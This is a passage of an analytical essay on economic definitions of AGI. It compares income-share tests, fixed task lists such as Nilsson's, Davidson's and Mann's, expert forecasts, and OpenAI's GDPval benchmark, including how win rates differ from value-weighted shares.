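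They then estimate how much each cause contributed to American workers leaving farming, and find that Engel's law was the main one until at least the 1960s. Differences in productivity growth mattered a good deal in the second half of the twentieth century. In the nineteenth century, though, they slowed the movement, because productivity was growing faster outside farming. Farm productivity pulled ahead only in the late 1930s. The decline of farming is therefore a weaker example of Baumol's cost disease than it looks.

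Farming may be a poor guide to what will happen to the value of some AI work. People can eat only so much, and they may want only so much bookkeeping. But they might go on wanting more medical research or entertainment however rich they become. AI work in those fields could keep a much larger share of spending than farming did, even after a similar fall in price.

A sector's share of output can also rise while it grows more slowly than the rest of the economy. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that British farm output grew about 2.3-fold between 1700 and 1801, while total output grew about 2.5-fold. Farming's share of output at current prices still rose from 26% to 31%, as farm prices climbed sharply relative to industrial ones.

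### Today's values or tomorrow's

In a 2025 LessWrong thread, ParrotRobot also started from mechanized farming to argue for current weights. More than half of England's people once worked in farming, ParrotRobot wrote, but it would make no sense to claim that farm machines meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. ParrotRobot therefore argued that an AI should have to earn more than half of GDP even after the economy has adjusted, with labor earning far less than half.

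A user called robo disagreed, and imagined someone in 1800 who wants to know how much mechanized farming will matter to humanity. This person telephones 2025, asks what share of the economy is devoted to it, and gets a tiny number. The caller then asks about top hats, gets another tiny number, and concludes that neither will be important. Robo therefore preferred to use today's values. Robo worried about an AI that could do any remote worker's job and was "too cheap to meter", while human manual labor was still valuable. Remote work might then make up very little of the economy, so the AI would fail ParrotRobot's test because it was so cheap.

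ParrotRobot replied that people in that world wouldn't say they had AGI, because they could see that AI couldn't do most of what humans did all day. If work were valued at today's prices instead, ordinary software could meet robo's definition by gradually automating half of today's tasks over fifty years. That would feel like normal economic growth, and nobody would think AGI had arrived.

In another post in the thread, ParrotRobot explains Domar aggregation, the result in economics that a sector's effect on overall productivity growth is proportional to its revenue. In the farming example, a further 1% productivity gain in farming is worth about 0.06% of total spending. Current weights are therefore a good guide to the value of the next small improvement, but a poor guide to the total value of the machines, as the comparison with top hats shows. People would replace top hats with other hats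 if they disappeared, but without the machines, food would return to its old price and the 120 units that people now eat would cost 120, more than their entire income of 100.

ParrotRobot's objection about slow automation is also correct, and farming is the best evidence for it. If someone had listed American work in 1800 and weighted it by the number of people doing it, farm machinery would eventually have taken over most of the list, and so would have counted as AGI. An evaluator can avoid this by using a recent base year, as the forecaster Tom Davidson does, and setting a deadline, so that automating half of the list counts if it takes five years but not if it takes fifty. They can also require the same system to do most of the work, which would exclude a combine harvester.

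The current-weights test is harder to repair in robo's scenario. The AI's small share of the economy accurately reflects what people pay for its work, so better data won't help. For someone in 2025 deciding how to prepare, robo's version is more useful because it describes a change to existing work that people can list. ParrotRobot's version is better for predicting whether people in the future will call what they have AGI, which is a reasonable thing to want from a definition but matters less for planning.

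A similar argument took place on the same forum about five years earlier. In a 2020 essay about when AGI might arrive, the AI researcher Alex Irpan defined it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "almost all (95%+) economically valuable work". One reader objected that machines had already automated more than 95% of the work people did two hundred years ago, which was mostly farming, and that we don't spend 95% of GDP on farming today. The reader asked whether Irpan meant that 95% of GDP would go to computing, that unemployment would reach 95%, or that computers would do 95% of the jobs people do now.

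The last of these uses base-year weights and is closest to what most people would take Irpan to mean. But the reader saw a difficulty with it too, because jobs change so much that eventually neither a person nor a computer is clearly doing the old one. For example, a combine harvester cuts and threshes grain in a single pass, so it doesn't match the job of either the man with the scythe or the man with the flail. An evaluator would have to decide which old tasks the new machine had replaced, and an earlier base year would require more of these decisions.

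The reader also suggested a version that avoids lists of jobs, in which total spending on computing reaches 20 times all wages. That is roughly a 95% share for computing if we ignore all other income. The reader suspected this might never happen, even with AI far beyond human ability.

### AI's share of income as a test

ParrotRobot's test has a lower threshold, with AI income above half of GDP. An advantage of the test is that nobody has to list tasks or judge whether a machine did them well. ParrotRobot also pointed out that, in a simple model of the economy as a long row of tasks, AI earning more than half of income corresponds to AI doing more than half of the tasks.

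*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models tasks as a row in which machines do those below a certain point and people do the rest. The model uses σ to measure how well the result of one task can replace the result of another, such as a repaired roof for a legal contract. Labor's share of costs equals its share of the tasks only when σ is exactly 1. For any other value, it also depends on wages and on what the machines cost. σ doesn't measure how well a machine can replace a person within a task, because the model assumes that machines replace people perfectly in the tasks they can do.

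We can see how much this matters by using the share formula with AI that does its tasks at a hundredth of what people charge for theirs. For simplicity, all the money spent on AI's tasks counts as AI income:

| Share of tasks AI does | AI's income share, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 20% | 71% |
| 80% | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% | 99% |

If tasks are poor substitutes, an AI that does 80% of them receives only 29% of income and fails ParrotRobot's test. It would need to do about 91% of them to pass, close to Irpan's 95%. If tasks are good substitutes, an AI that does only a fifth of them passes easily. The same income share can therefore mean that AI does nearly all tasks or that it does a few extremely cheaply, and we need to know σ to tell which.

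The table also shows two opposing effects on AI's income share when tasks are poor substitutes. The share falls when AI becomes cheaper at tasks it already does and rises when AI takes on new ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models both effects and finds that when tasks are complements or weak substitutes, the spread to new tasks eventually outweighs the fall in AI's price. In the limit, the economy becomes fully automated and the share of income going to capital (the machines' owners) approaches 100%. AI's income share could therefore stay low for a long time while its work became cheaper, then rise steeply as it took over the last human tasks. In robo's scenario, the share would stay low until machines could replace human hands.

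#### What happens when AI can do everything

Economists generally expect full automation to lower the labor share. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review several kinds of model and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labor share. But even with a labor share close to zero, people could still be working, and their wages might not have fallen.

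In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. In his model, either people or computers can do each task, and α is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human work. AGI has arrived once α is finite for every task, even if α is very large. Every task can then be automated, but automating some of them may not be worthwhile, because computing is limited and may be more useful elsewhere.

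Even if machines can do every task, it can be more efficient to leave some tasks to people. Suppose an hour on a computing cluster produces either 20 contracts or 4 lesson plans, while a person produces one of either in an hour. The cluster is faster at both, but in the time it takes to write a lesson plan, it could have drafted five contracts. A person who writes a lesson plan gives up only one contract. If a person writes the lesson plan instead of the cluster, the cluster can draft five more contracts, so leaving people idle would be wasteful. This is comparative advantage, which also explains why a country buys goods that it could make more efficiently itself. It guarantees that people can do useful work, but not that the work will pay well.

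Restrepo adds that a strict division, with lesson plans for people and contracts for computers, would not last if the economy needed more and more of both. In his model the number of people is fixed while computing grows without limit, so the supply of lesson plans would limit growth. He calls work that the economy needs more of in order to keep growing a bottleneck, and proves that computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do it alongside them. Supplementary work, his term for work the economy can keep growing without, may still be done entirely by people. His possible examples include hospitality, crafts, judicial work and the work of academic economists.

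In the long run, a person's wage depends on the computing it would take to replace them. In the example, an hour of human work is worth at most a quarter of an hour on a cluster, since nobody would pay more for a lesson plan than it costs to have a cluster write one. A thousand people can therefore earn at most as much as 250 clusters. Labor's share is at most half in an economy with 250 clusters and at most 1% in one with 24,750, even if all thousand people still have jobs and earn the same as before. Restrepo finds that total wages are higher than they were before AGI, as long as computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people also have to compete with AI for land or energy, the argument for higher wages no longer holds.

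Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms and describe his results as "a possible — and radical — future". But his definition is about what computing can do, and the income test gives a different result while computing is scarce. Suppose there are only 25 clusters for the thousand people. A person can write a contract in an hour, so a contract can't sell for much more than an hour's wages, and a cluster earns at most 20 times a person's wage. The clusters together then receive no more than a third of all income. They outperform people at every task in the economy, so they are AGI on any reading of OpenAI's charter, but they fail ParrotRobot's test.

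By Restrepo's estimates, this period could be long. Using a 2023 estimate, he puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second. He puts the computing equivalent of human work at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second per person, for billions of people. To match even one billion people, capacity would have to grow between a thousandfold and a millionfold. These estimates are extremely rough, and AI might need much less computing than a brain to do the same job. But they show that an income test measures how much computing the economy has as well as what AI can do with it.

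Restrepo expects automation to spread gradually if it is limited by a shortage of computing. If computing is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks, people who can do those tasks will earn a large premium that disappears suddenly when a method is found. Labor's share of income could therefore look healthy shortly before it collapses, so a test based on it would give little warning.

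AI's income is also hard to measure in practice, as farming shows. USDA figures put employee pay on American farms and ranches at $40 billion, and pay in the activities that supply them at $118.7 billion. Some of the income from farm machinery therefore goes to people in factories and fuel depots. Some goes to the farmer who owns the tractor, mixed in with the return on the land and on the farmer's own work. A statistician would have to separate all of these to calculate tractors' share of GDP, and it would be just as hard to separate AI's income from the rest of the profits of a law firm that uses it to draft contracts.

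## Tests and forecasts that fix the list of work in advance

AI's share of income changes whenever prices change, even if AI can do the same work as before. An alternative is to list the work at the start and measure AI against that list throughout the test. Nils Nilsson's employment test uses a fixed list of job titles, and Tom Davidson's forecasting model uses a fixed list of tasks and what people earned from them in 2020. Benjamin Mann's economic Turing test uses a basket of jobs, which an evaluator could fix or update.

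### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed his test in 2005 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). Progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably.

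Nilsson took his examples from a list of more than 1,500 job classifications in America's Job Bank, a US government job-listing service. The 22 he printed include paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, home health aide and geographer. Every job counts equally, adding about 0.07 percentage points to the score on a list of 1,500. Being able to replace geographers therefore adds as much to a machine's score as being able to replace retail salespeople, although there are far more salespeople.

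Nine of the list's 22 examples, such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, are mainly physical. An AI without a body could therefore score at most 59% on them, and less if tour guides and shop assistants have to work in person. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls the test more demanding than two others that AI researchers had discussed. One requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the other requires it to enroll at a university and earn a degree. The Foresight Institute points out that a housekeeping job already includes making coffee.

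Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. His answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs. But most individuals could do only a few of them acceptably. Nilsson's wording also lets machines divide the jobs among themselves, because it refers to "AI programs" in the plural. Fifteen hundred narrow programs, each able to do only one job, would get the maximum score.

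An employer is the natural judge, since "acceptably" is the standard employers apply to their staff. It is lower than the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people. An AI proofreader that was only as good as an ordinary one would be acceptable.

The list of job titles stays fixed. A score of 60% in 2015 would have meant that machines could do 60% of the jobs on a list from 2005, regardless of changes in pay or the number of people in those jobs. But the work under a title can change. An evaluator in 2015 would have had to choose whether to test machines on a programmer's job as it was in 2005 or as it was in 2015. With the newer version, the score could fall even if no machine had become worse.

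### Davidson's 20% and 100% milestones

In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson tried to forecast how long AI would take to go from being economically important to being able to do all mental work, which he calls takeoff speed. He defines AGI as AI that could "readily" perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and his forecast starts from AI that could readily automate 20% of them.

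A cognitive task, in his sense, is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain. A plumber's decision about how to fix a leak counts, but turning the wrench doesn't. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, weights each task by its share of everything people earned in 2020, calculated from the hours they spent on it and their hourly pay. Both the tasks and their values therefore stay fixed.

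"Readily" adds two conditions. Organizations must be able to profit from doing the engineering and reorganizing the work so that AI can perform the task, and they must be able to finish those changes within a year if they make them a priority. For example, if a hospital would have to spend three years rebuilding its records system before an AI could handle its billing, the AI can't readily do the billing. If the changes would take six months and be profitable, the AI can readily do it, even if no hospital has made them.

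Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. One working copy of an AI is enough to perform a task, but automating it requires enough copies to replace everyone who does it. He expected the distinction to make little difference in practice because, by his estimate, renting enough computing to match a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour.

Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% would be too low, because AI could reach it through one or two isolated successes such as driving, and 50% too high, because by then AI might already be transforming the economy. World GDP was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to workers, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He expects the automated tasks to shrink as a share of GDP, as farming did, but this doesn't affect his milestones because the weights stay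 at their 2020 values.

#### From percentages to years

Davidson uses effective compute to get from a percentage of tasks to a date. Effective compute is the amount of computing that goes into training an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. His best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. He can then estimate how long it will take to close this gap by forecasting how fast effective compute will grow.

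In his simplest calculation, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the 10,000-fold increase that takes AI from 20% to 100% takes eight years. His full model adds several things, most importantly that AI speeds up AI research as it improves. With his best-guess inputs, it gives five years. When he ran it many times with different inputs, the median was about three years. One run in ten gave less than 0.8 years, and one in ten gave more than 12.5.

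The gap is the weakest part of this. Davidson considers any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible. The correlation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a gap near the bottom of that range. But if some tasks require AI to train on projects that last months, the gap could be well over 100,000. Its size depends on which tasks turn out to be hardest, because AGI has to do those too.

Nobody can judge whether AI has reached either milestone. *Takeoff speeds report* says that most of its percentages are not straightforward to measure. Davidson made a rough check by comparing the size of the AI market, estimated at $10 billion to $100 billion, with 1% of the world's pay, which was about $500 billion. He concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. That estimate could easily be too low, because spending on AI depends on adoption and prices as well as on what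 AI can do.

A score of 20% in 2030 would mean that AI could readily do the work that made up a fifth of the total value of cognitive work in 2020. The score keeps that meaning however prices change, but it doesn't measure how much of the work being done in 2030 can be done by AI. Part of the target also moves, even though the weights are fixed. If AI takes over writing emails and people spend the extra time coding, more copies of the AI are needed to replace everyone who codes.

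### Mann's trial hire

In the interview transcribed in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann describes an economic Turing test, which he says he likes but didn't invent. An employer takes on an agent for a trial of one to three months and then decides whether to hire it. If the employer says yes and the agent turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role. Mann counts AI that passes for half of a basket of jobs, weighted by money, as transformative AI, a term he prefers to AGI.

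Leaving the judgment to employers is a strength because they know what a job involves, including parts that nobody would put on a list of tasks, such as noticing that a customer is about to leave. A trial of several weeks also tests whether an AI can learn on the job, which is where Cotra thought AI agents were weakest. But some mistakes take much longer than three months to discover. An employer may rate an actuary highly for years before finding out that the actuary underestimated how long the company's pensioners would live.

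A single hire isn't much evidence either. Suppose employers keep 80% of the people they take on for a trial, and would keep a certain AI 40% of the time. The AI is clearly worse than the usual candidate, but it still has a 40% chance of passing if only one employer tries it. An evaluator would need many trials for each role, and would have to keep the employers from guessing which candidates were machines. Employers would soon recognize an AI that answered every email within two seconds, even at four in the morning.

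Statisticians update the basket of goods they use to measure inflation as people's shopping changes, but Mann doesn't say whether to update his basket of jobs. If the basket stays as it was in 2025, an AI that passes in 2035 could get hired for jobs that made up half of the pay in the 2025 basket. If the basket changes every year, an AI that passes could get hired for half of the work people do that year, measured by pay, but it could fail the next year.

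A fixed basket is also hard to use in a test that depends on employers. Once machines do nearly all translation, hardly any firm will advertise for a translator, so the evaluator would have to stage a 2025 translation job and find someone to act as the employer. This might not bother Mann, who says the exact thresholds matter little and uses the test mainly to indicate when large economic changes are likely, but anyone who wanted to bet on a date would have to settle these details.

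### When a third of the work is new

Suppose an evaluator draws up a fixed list of tasks in 2025, and by 2035 AI can do 90% of the list by value. By then, people have also taken up tasks that nobody did in 2025, and these make up a third of the economy.

If the old tasks have kept their relative values, AI can do 90% of the remaining two-thirds, or 60% of current work, before we count any new tasks. But AI has probably made the tasks it can do cheaper, so their share of spending may have fallen, as farming's did. Suppose they now account for only half of the value of the old tasks. AI can then do half of two-thirds, or 33% of current work. The total also depends on how many of the new tasks AI can do:

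| Share of current work AI can do | No new tasks | Half of the new tasks | All new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks keep their relative values | 60% | 77% | 93% |
| AI's tasks fall to half the value of old work | 33% | 50% | 67% |

The score on the 2025 basket is 90% in all six cases. An evaluator who knows only that score can't tell whether AI can do a third of the economy's work or nearly all of it. People tend to move into work that machines can't do, which makes the left-hand column more likely than it would be if new tasks appeared at random. But an AI general enough to do 90% of what people did in 2025 could probably do much of the work they came up with later.

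Old tasks can change too. Mann says that Claude was writing about 95% of Anthropic's code by July 2025, or, put another way, that the team was writing 10 or 20 times as much code. If both figures are right, people were still writing between half as much code as before (5% of 10) and the same amount (5% of 20). It is hard to say whether Claude had taken over the old work or added new work, even for a task as familiar as writing code. Mann also says that AI was resolving 82% of requests at a customer service company without human help, which left the staff with the harder cases. A customer service job on an old list is therefore easier than the job people with the same title do now.

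Davidson acknowledges that the economy doesn't literally have a fixed set of tasks and that AI itself will help to create new ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects OpenAI's charter definition because evaluators would have to keep testing AI on an ever-growing set of tasks, and recommends measuring how quickly AI learns new tasks instead. In the example, an evaluator could pick some of the tasks that first appeared after 2025 and record how long AI took to reach a professional standard in each. That would help to show which column of the table applied.

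Forecasters still have a good reason to keep the list fixed. Two people who bet in 2025 about AI in 2035 need to be able to tell who won. If the list changes in the meantime, they have to predict what work people will invent and what it will pay, as well as how good AI will be. Aguilera Briones notes that the forecasters' usual threshold, 90% of 2025 roles, counts roles that AI could feasibly automate, so they don't have to predict how quickly firms will adopt AI either.

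A fixed question also lets researchers compare forecasts over time. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. If the definitions had changed between the surveys, researchers could not have told how much of these shifts came from new opinions about AI.

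An evaluator can publish, alongside the score, the share of current work that the old basket still covers. "AI can do 90% of a basket that covers two-thirds of current work" is clumsy, but it shows readers that the basket leaves out the other third. The coverage figure doesn't correct for changes in the value of the old tasks, because that correction requires current weights.

### When a fixed list does no harm

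New jobs wouldn't matter if they only rearranged old tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) build an economic model on roughly this assumption. They divide human work into unchanging "atomistic tasks", which correspond to basic functions of the brain. These are much smaller than the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For example, O*NET lists teaching as one of economists' tasks, but teaching involves recalling theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions and keeping track of the lesson plan, among many other things.

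They give prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, as an example of apparently new work. A prompt engineer decides what result they want, writes a first prompt, reads the output, judges it and decides whether to try again. People did all of these things long before generative AI. The argument is plausible at this level, since the human brain hasn't changed since 2020 and people will have to do any new job with the same brain.

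But a fixed list is harmless only if it consists of these elementary tasks, and nobody has such a list. The lists people use contain jobs or O*NET-sized tasks, and Korinek and Suh agree that innovation creates new jobs and new tasks of that size. AI also has to be able to combine the elementary tasks it can do. An AI that can prepare slides and answer questions may still lose track of the plan halfway through a class. Keeping track of the plan is, in principle, another elementary task, but a test that examined each skill separately could easily leave it out.

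Even with a perfect list of elementary tasks, AI's score stays accurate as jobs change only if AI can do all the tasks, or if new jobs use them in the same proportions as old jobs. Suppose all work consists of ten elementary tasks that take equal amounts of time, and AI can do nine of them, so it scores 90%. The tenth is judging whether a piece of work is what the client wanted. If people in new jobs spend 60% of their time on that task because they are checking what AI has produced, AI can do only 40% of the work in those jobs, even though they involve no new elementary tasks.

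Davidson's definition of AGI is therefore much less vulnerable to changes in work than his 20% starting point or Mann's 50% threshold. If AI can do 100% of the elementary tasks, it doesn't matter how people rearrange them, whereas at 20% or 50%, new work could consist mostly of tasks AI can't do.

#### How far a threshold can move a date

Korinek and Suh's model also shows how much the choice of percentage can matter. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing a machine needs to do them, and assume machines can do every task below a limit that rises exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines can eventually do them all. This takes 20 years in their baseline AGI scenario and five in an aggressive one.

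If there is no maximum, machines can keep taking over tasks forever without finishing. In the business-as-usual version, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period. If that fraction is half per decade, machines can do 50% of tasks after 10 years, 90% after 33 and 99% after 66, but never 100%. Two forecasters who agreed about the speed of progress would give dates 23 years apart if one defined AGI as 50% of tasks and the other as 90%, and a third who required 100% would predict that AGI will never arrive.

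### How the wording changes the forecast

Actual forecasts show gaps of a similar size. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The AI is compared with human performance in 2025 and can cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

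The survey includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). They forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so they are judges as well as forecasters. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

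People who quote "2050" often leave out the assumption that AGI arrives this century. Under the same assumption, the experts' median answers also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would put the overall chance of AGI at 40% by 2050, half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century, and at 50% only by the late 2050s.

The same panel gave much earlier dates for a narrower milestone, AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, about two decades before their dates for AGI. The same people made both forecasts at the same time, so the difference must come from the milestones. Even these dates may be too late, because the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed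 80% of the time on tasks that take people up to about three and a half hours, and METR measured just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model during the survey.

Mann's test covers more than software but is still much looser than the panel's definition of AGI. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, he thinks AI will probably pass it by 2027 or 2028.

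| Milestone | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets hired for half of jobs, weighted by money | Mann | 2027–2028 |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Superforecasters; experts | 2028; 2030 |
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters; experts | 2047; 2050 |

Mann's date is about 20 years earlier than the panel's dates for AGI. The wording could explain much of that gap, but not certainly all of it, because Mann is also a different forecaster and helps to run an AI company. His test requires AI to be good enough to hire, while the panel's definition requires it to beat nine professionals out of ten. AI can also pass his test while failing at half of the basket, whereas a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay the panel's date. The panel's definition is more lenient about cost. An AI that costs $200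 an hour for work that people do for $50 could meet it, but few employers would hire that AI, and it wouldn't be profitable enough to satisfy Davidson's definition.

Davidson's model can be used to estimate how much the definition alone changes a forecast. He compares the model with an earlier forecast of transformative AI, which he treats as easier to reach than AGI, and assumes that AGI takes ten times as much effective compute to train. At the growth rate in his simplest calculation, effective compute grows tenfold in two years. His median date for AGI was 2043, so on these assumptions his median date for transformative AI would be around 2041, or slightly later if AI were already speeding up research.

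Some forecasters don't use a list. The AI Futures Project, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition still applies as coding changes, because it compares the total value of the AI with the total value of the engineers in their current jobs. But no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to rely on what the company says it would do.

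Small differences between forecasts mean little unless the wording is identical. Sarma and colleagues report that a survey's framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The seven-year gap between Davidson's 2043 and the expert panel's 2050 is smaller than that, and the two forecasts also use different definitions.

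## GDPval and the comparison of AI with professionals task by task

Davidson could only roughly guess how much of his list AI could do, and Mann's test would need employers to run months of trials. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that is much easier to run. AI models do realistic office work from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the results with work by someone in the same field. The benchmark is named after GDP, which OpenAI used to choose the occupations but not to score the results. GDPval therefore tests whether AI outperforms professionals on individual tasks, rather than how much economic value it produces.

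### How OpenAI built the test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, measured by value added. These sectors include manufacturing, finance, health care and government. In each sector, the researchers ranked occupations by total pay and took the top five that were mainly digital, except in retail, which supplied only four.

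GDPval classed an occupation as mainly digital, and kept it, if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, with tasks weighted by survey ratings of how frequent, important and relevant they were. The tasks came from O*NET, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labeled each one as digital or not. Lawyers and software developers qualified, but so did concierges, registered nurses and police supervisors.

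People in the 44 occupations GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP. That total includes nurses' pay for giving injections, for example, but GDPval tests only computer work, such as writing a care plan. An AI could therefore get a perfect score and still be unable to do much of the work these people are paid for.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own jobs. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports into a single report on an insurance claim. With each task, the writer supplied a finished piece of work for comparison. Other people reviewed each task about five times. The average task takes a professional around seven hours. There are 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and bases its headline scores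 on these.

For the launch results, the researchers ran each model three times on every public task. Three graders from the same occupation then compared each result with the professional's version and judged it better, as good or worse. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders weren't told which version came from a machine, but they could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

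The human graders often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 71%, on a scale where choosing "better" or "worse" at random would score 50%. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time but was less reliable when grading strong OpenAI models. The headline scores use human graders.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work matched or beat the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 scored about 39%, and GPT-4o, from spring 2024, scored 12.5%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for Epoch AI.

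These scores count ties in the AI's favor, so an AI that scores 50% is still behind professionals. If two equally good lawyers tied in 20% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each would win or tie 60% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was well past parity, with 60% wins, 14% ties and 26% losses. The charter's word "outperform" suggests that we should count only wins, and by that measure too GPT-5.2 Pro came out ahead in most comparisons.

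Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version called GDPval-AA, whose results aren't comparable with these percentages. It uses the public tasks but leaves out the professionals' work. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the models' answers with each other, and the results are converted into Elo ratings like those of chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, but the ratings don't show whether either model is better than a professional. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on this version, and Brand and Burnham thought it might therefore beat 74% on the official test, but a rating can't be converted into an official score.

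### A win rate and a share of value

Every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so each one determines about 2.3% of the GDPval score. Concierges count as much as software developers, just as geographers count as much as retail salespeople on Nilsson's list. Within an occupation, a half-hour task counts as much as one that takes two weeks. We can write the score and the corresponding share of value like this:

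win rate = Σ w_i / N

value share = Σ v_i w_i / Σ v_i

Here w_i is the fraction of comparisons that the AI wins or ties on task i, v_i is the task's value, and N is the number of tasks. The two formulas give the same answer if every task has the same value, or if the AI does equally well on cheap and expensive tasks. Otherwise they can be far apart, as in this invented test with five tasks:

| Task | Hours × hourly wage | Value | AI's work |
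|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer's complaint | 1 × $20 | $20 | Better |
| Plan a week's deliveries | 2 × $25 | $50 | As good |
| Summarize last month's sales | 4 × $30 | $120 | Better |
| Revise a supply contract | 5 × $70 | $350 | Worse |
| Build a financial forecast | 10 × $46 | $460 | Worse |

The AI wins or ties three of the five tasks, so its win rate is 60%. Those three tasks are worth $190 of the $1,000 total, so its share of the value is 19%, far short of "most".

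The real tasks differ in value even more than these. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate each task's dollar value in the same way, multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. The 220 public tasks range from about $13 to $4,114. The average is $398, but half are worth less than $175 and three-quarters less than about $386. The lowest-value three-quarters are therefore worth at most $36,000 together, out of a total of about $87,700. An AI that matched the professionals on all of those tasks and failed at the rest would score 75%, almost the same as GPT-5.2 Pro, while doing at most 41% of the work by value.

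When GDPval launched, models tended to fail more often on the more valuable tasks, though no model's failures followed price exactly. Win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, and longer tasks are usually worth more. Weighting the launch scores by value would therefore probably have lowered them.

Dollar values per task still don't give a share of the economy's work, because they don't account for how often people do each task. Suppose the firm in the example answers a hundred complaints for every contract it revises, and does the other tasks as often as it revises contracts. Answering complaints is then worth $2,000, the total rises to $2,980, and the AI's share goes from 19% to 73%, which reverses the verdict again. To get the right weights, an evaluator would need the total wages paid for each task, and GDPval has only the cost of doing it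 once.

A win rate also doesn't show how reliable the AI is. An AI could score 50% by always matching the professional on half of the tasks and never on the other half, or by having an even chance on every task. A manager could give the first AI the half it does well without checking the results, but would have to check everything the second one produced.

#### Work that loses can still be useful

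OpenAI had another group of professionals review some of the tasks GPT-5 had lost to a professional. They judged GPT-5's work better in about 23% of their ratings, acceptable but weaker than the professional's in about 48%, and bad or worse in 29%. The 29% includes the roughly 3% of all ratings in which they considered the work catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer.

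If these ratings are typical of everything GPT-5 lost, about 82% of its work was usable, more than twice its headline score, and nearly 2% was catastrophic. An adequate report that loses the comparison counts as zero in the win rate, and so does a dangerous diagnosis. A measure of aggregate output would add the report's value and subtract the harm from the diagnosis. If one task in 55 ended in a catastrophe, at an average loss of $20,000, the loss would come to about $370 per task, nearly as much as the $398 that the average task is worth.

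#### Whether GDP should choose the tasks

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that OpenAI was wrong to use GDP even to choose the sample. They reason that AI's effects are very uneven and that the best models already cost more than they are worth for many tasks. Their own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to find out where a new model will be worth its price, but a poor test of whether AI can do most valuable work, because it samples the fields where they expect AI to matter most.

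### "100 times faster and cheaper"

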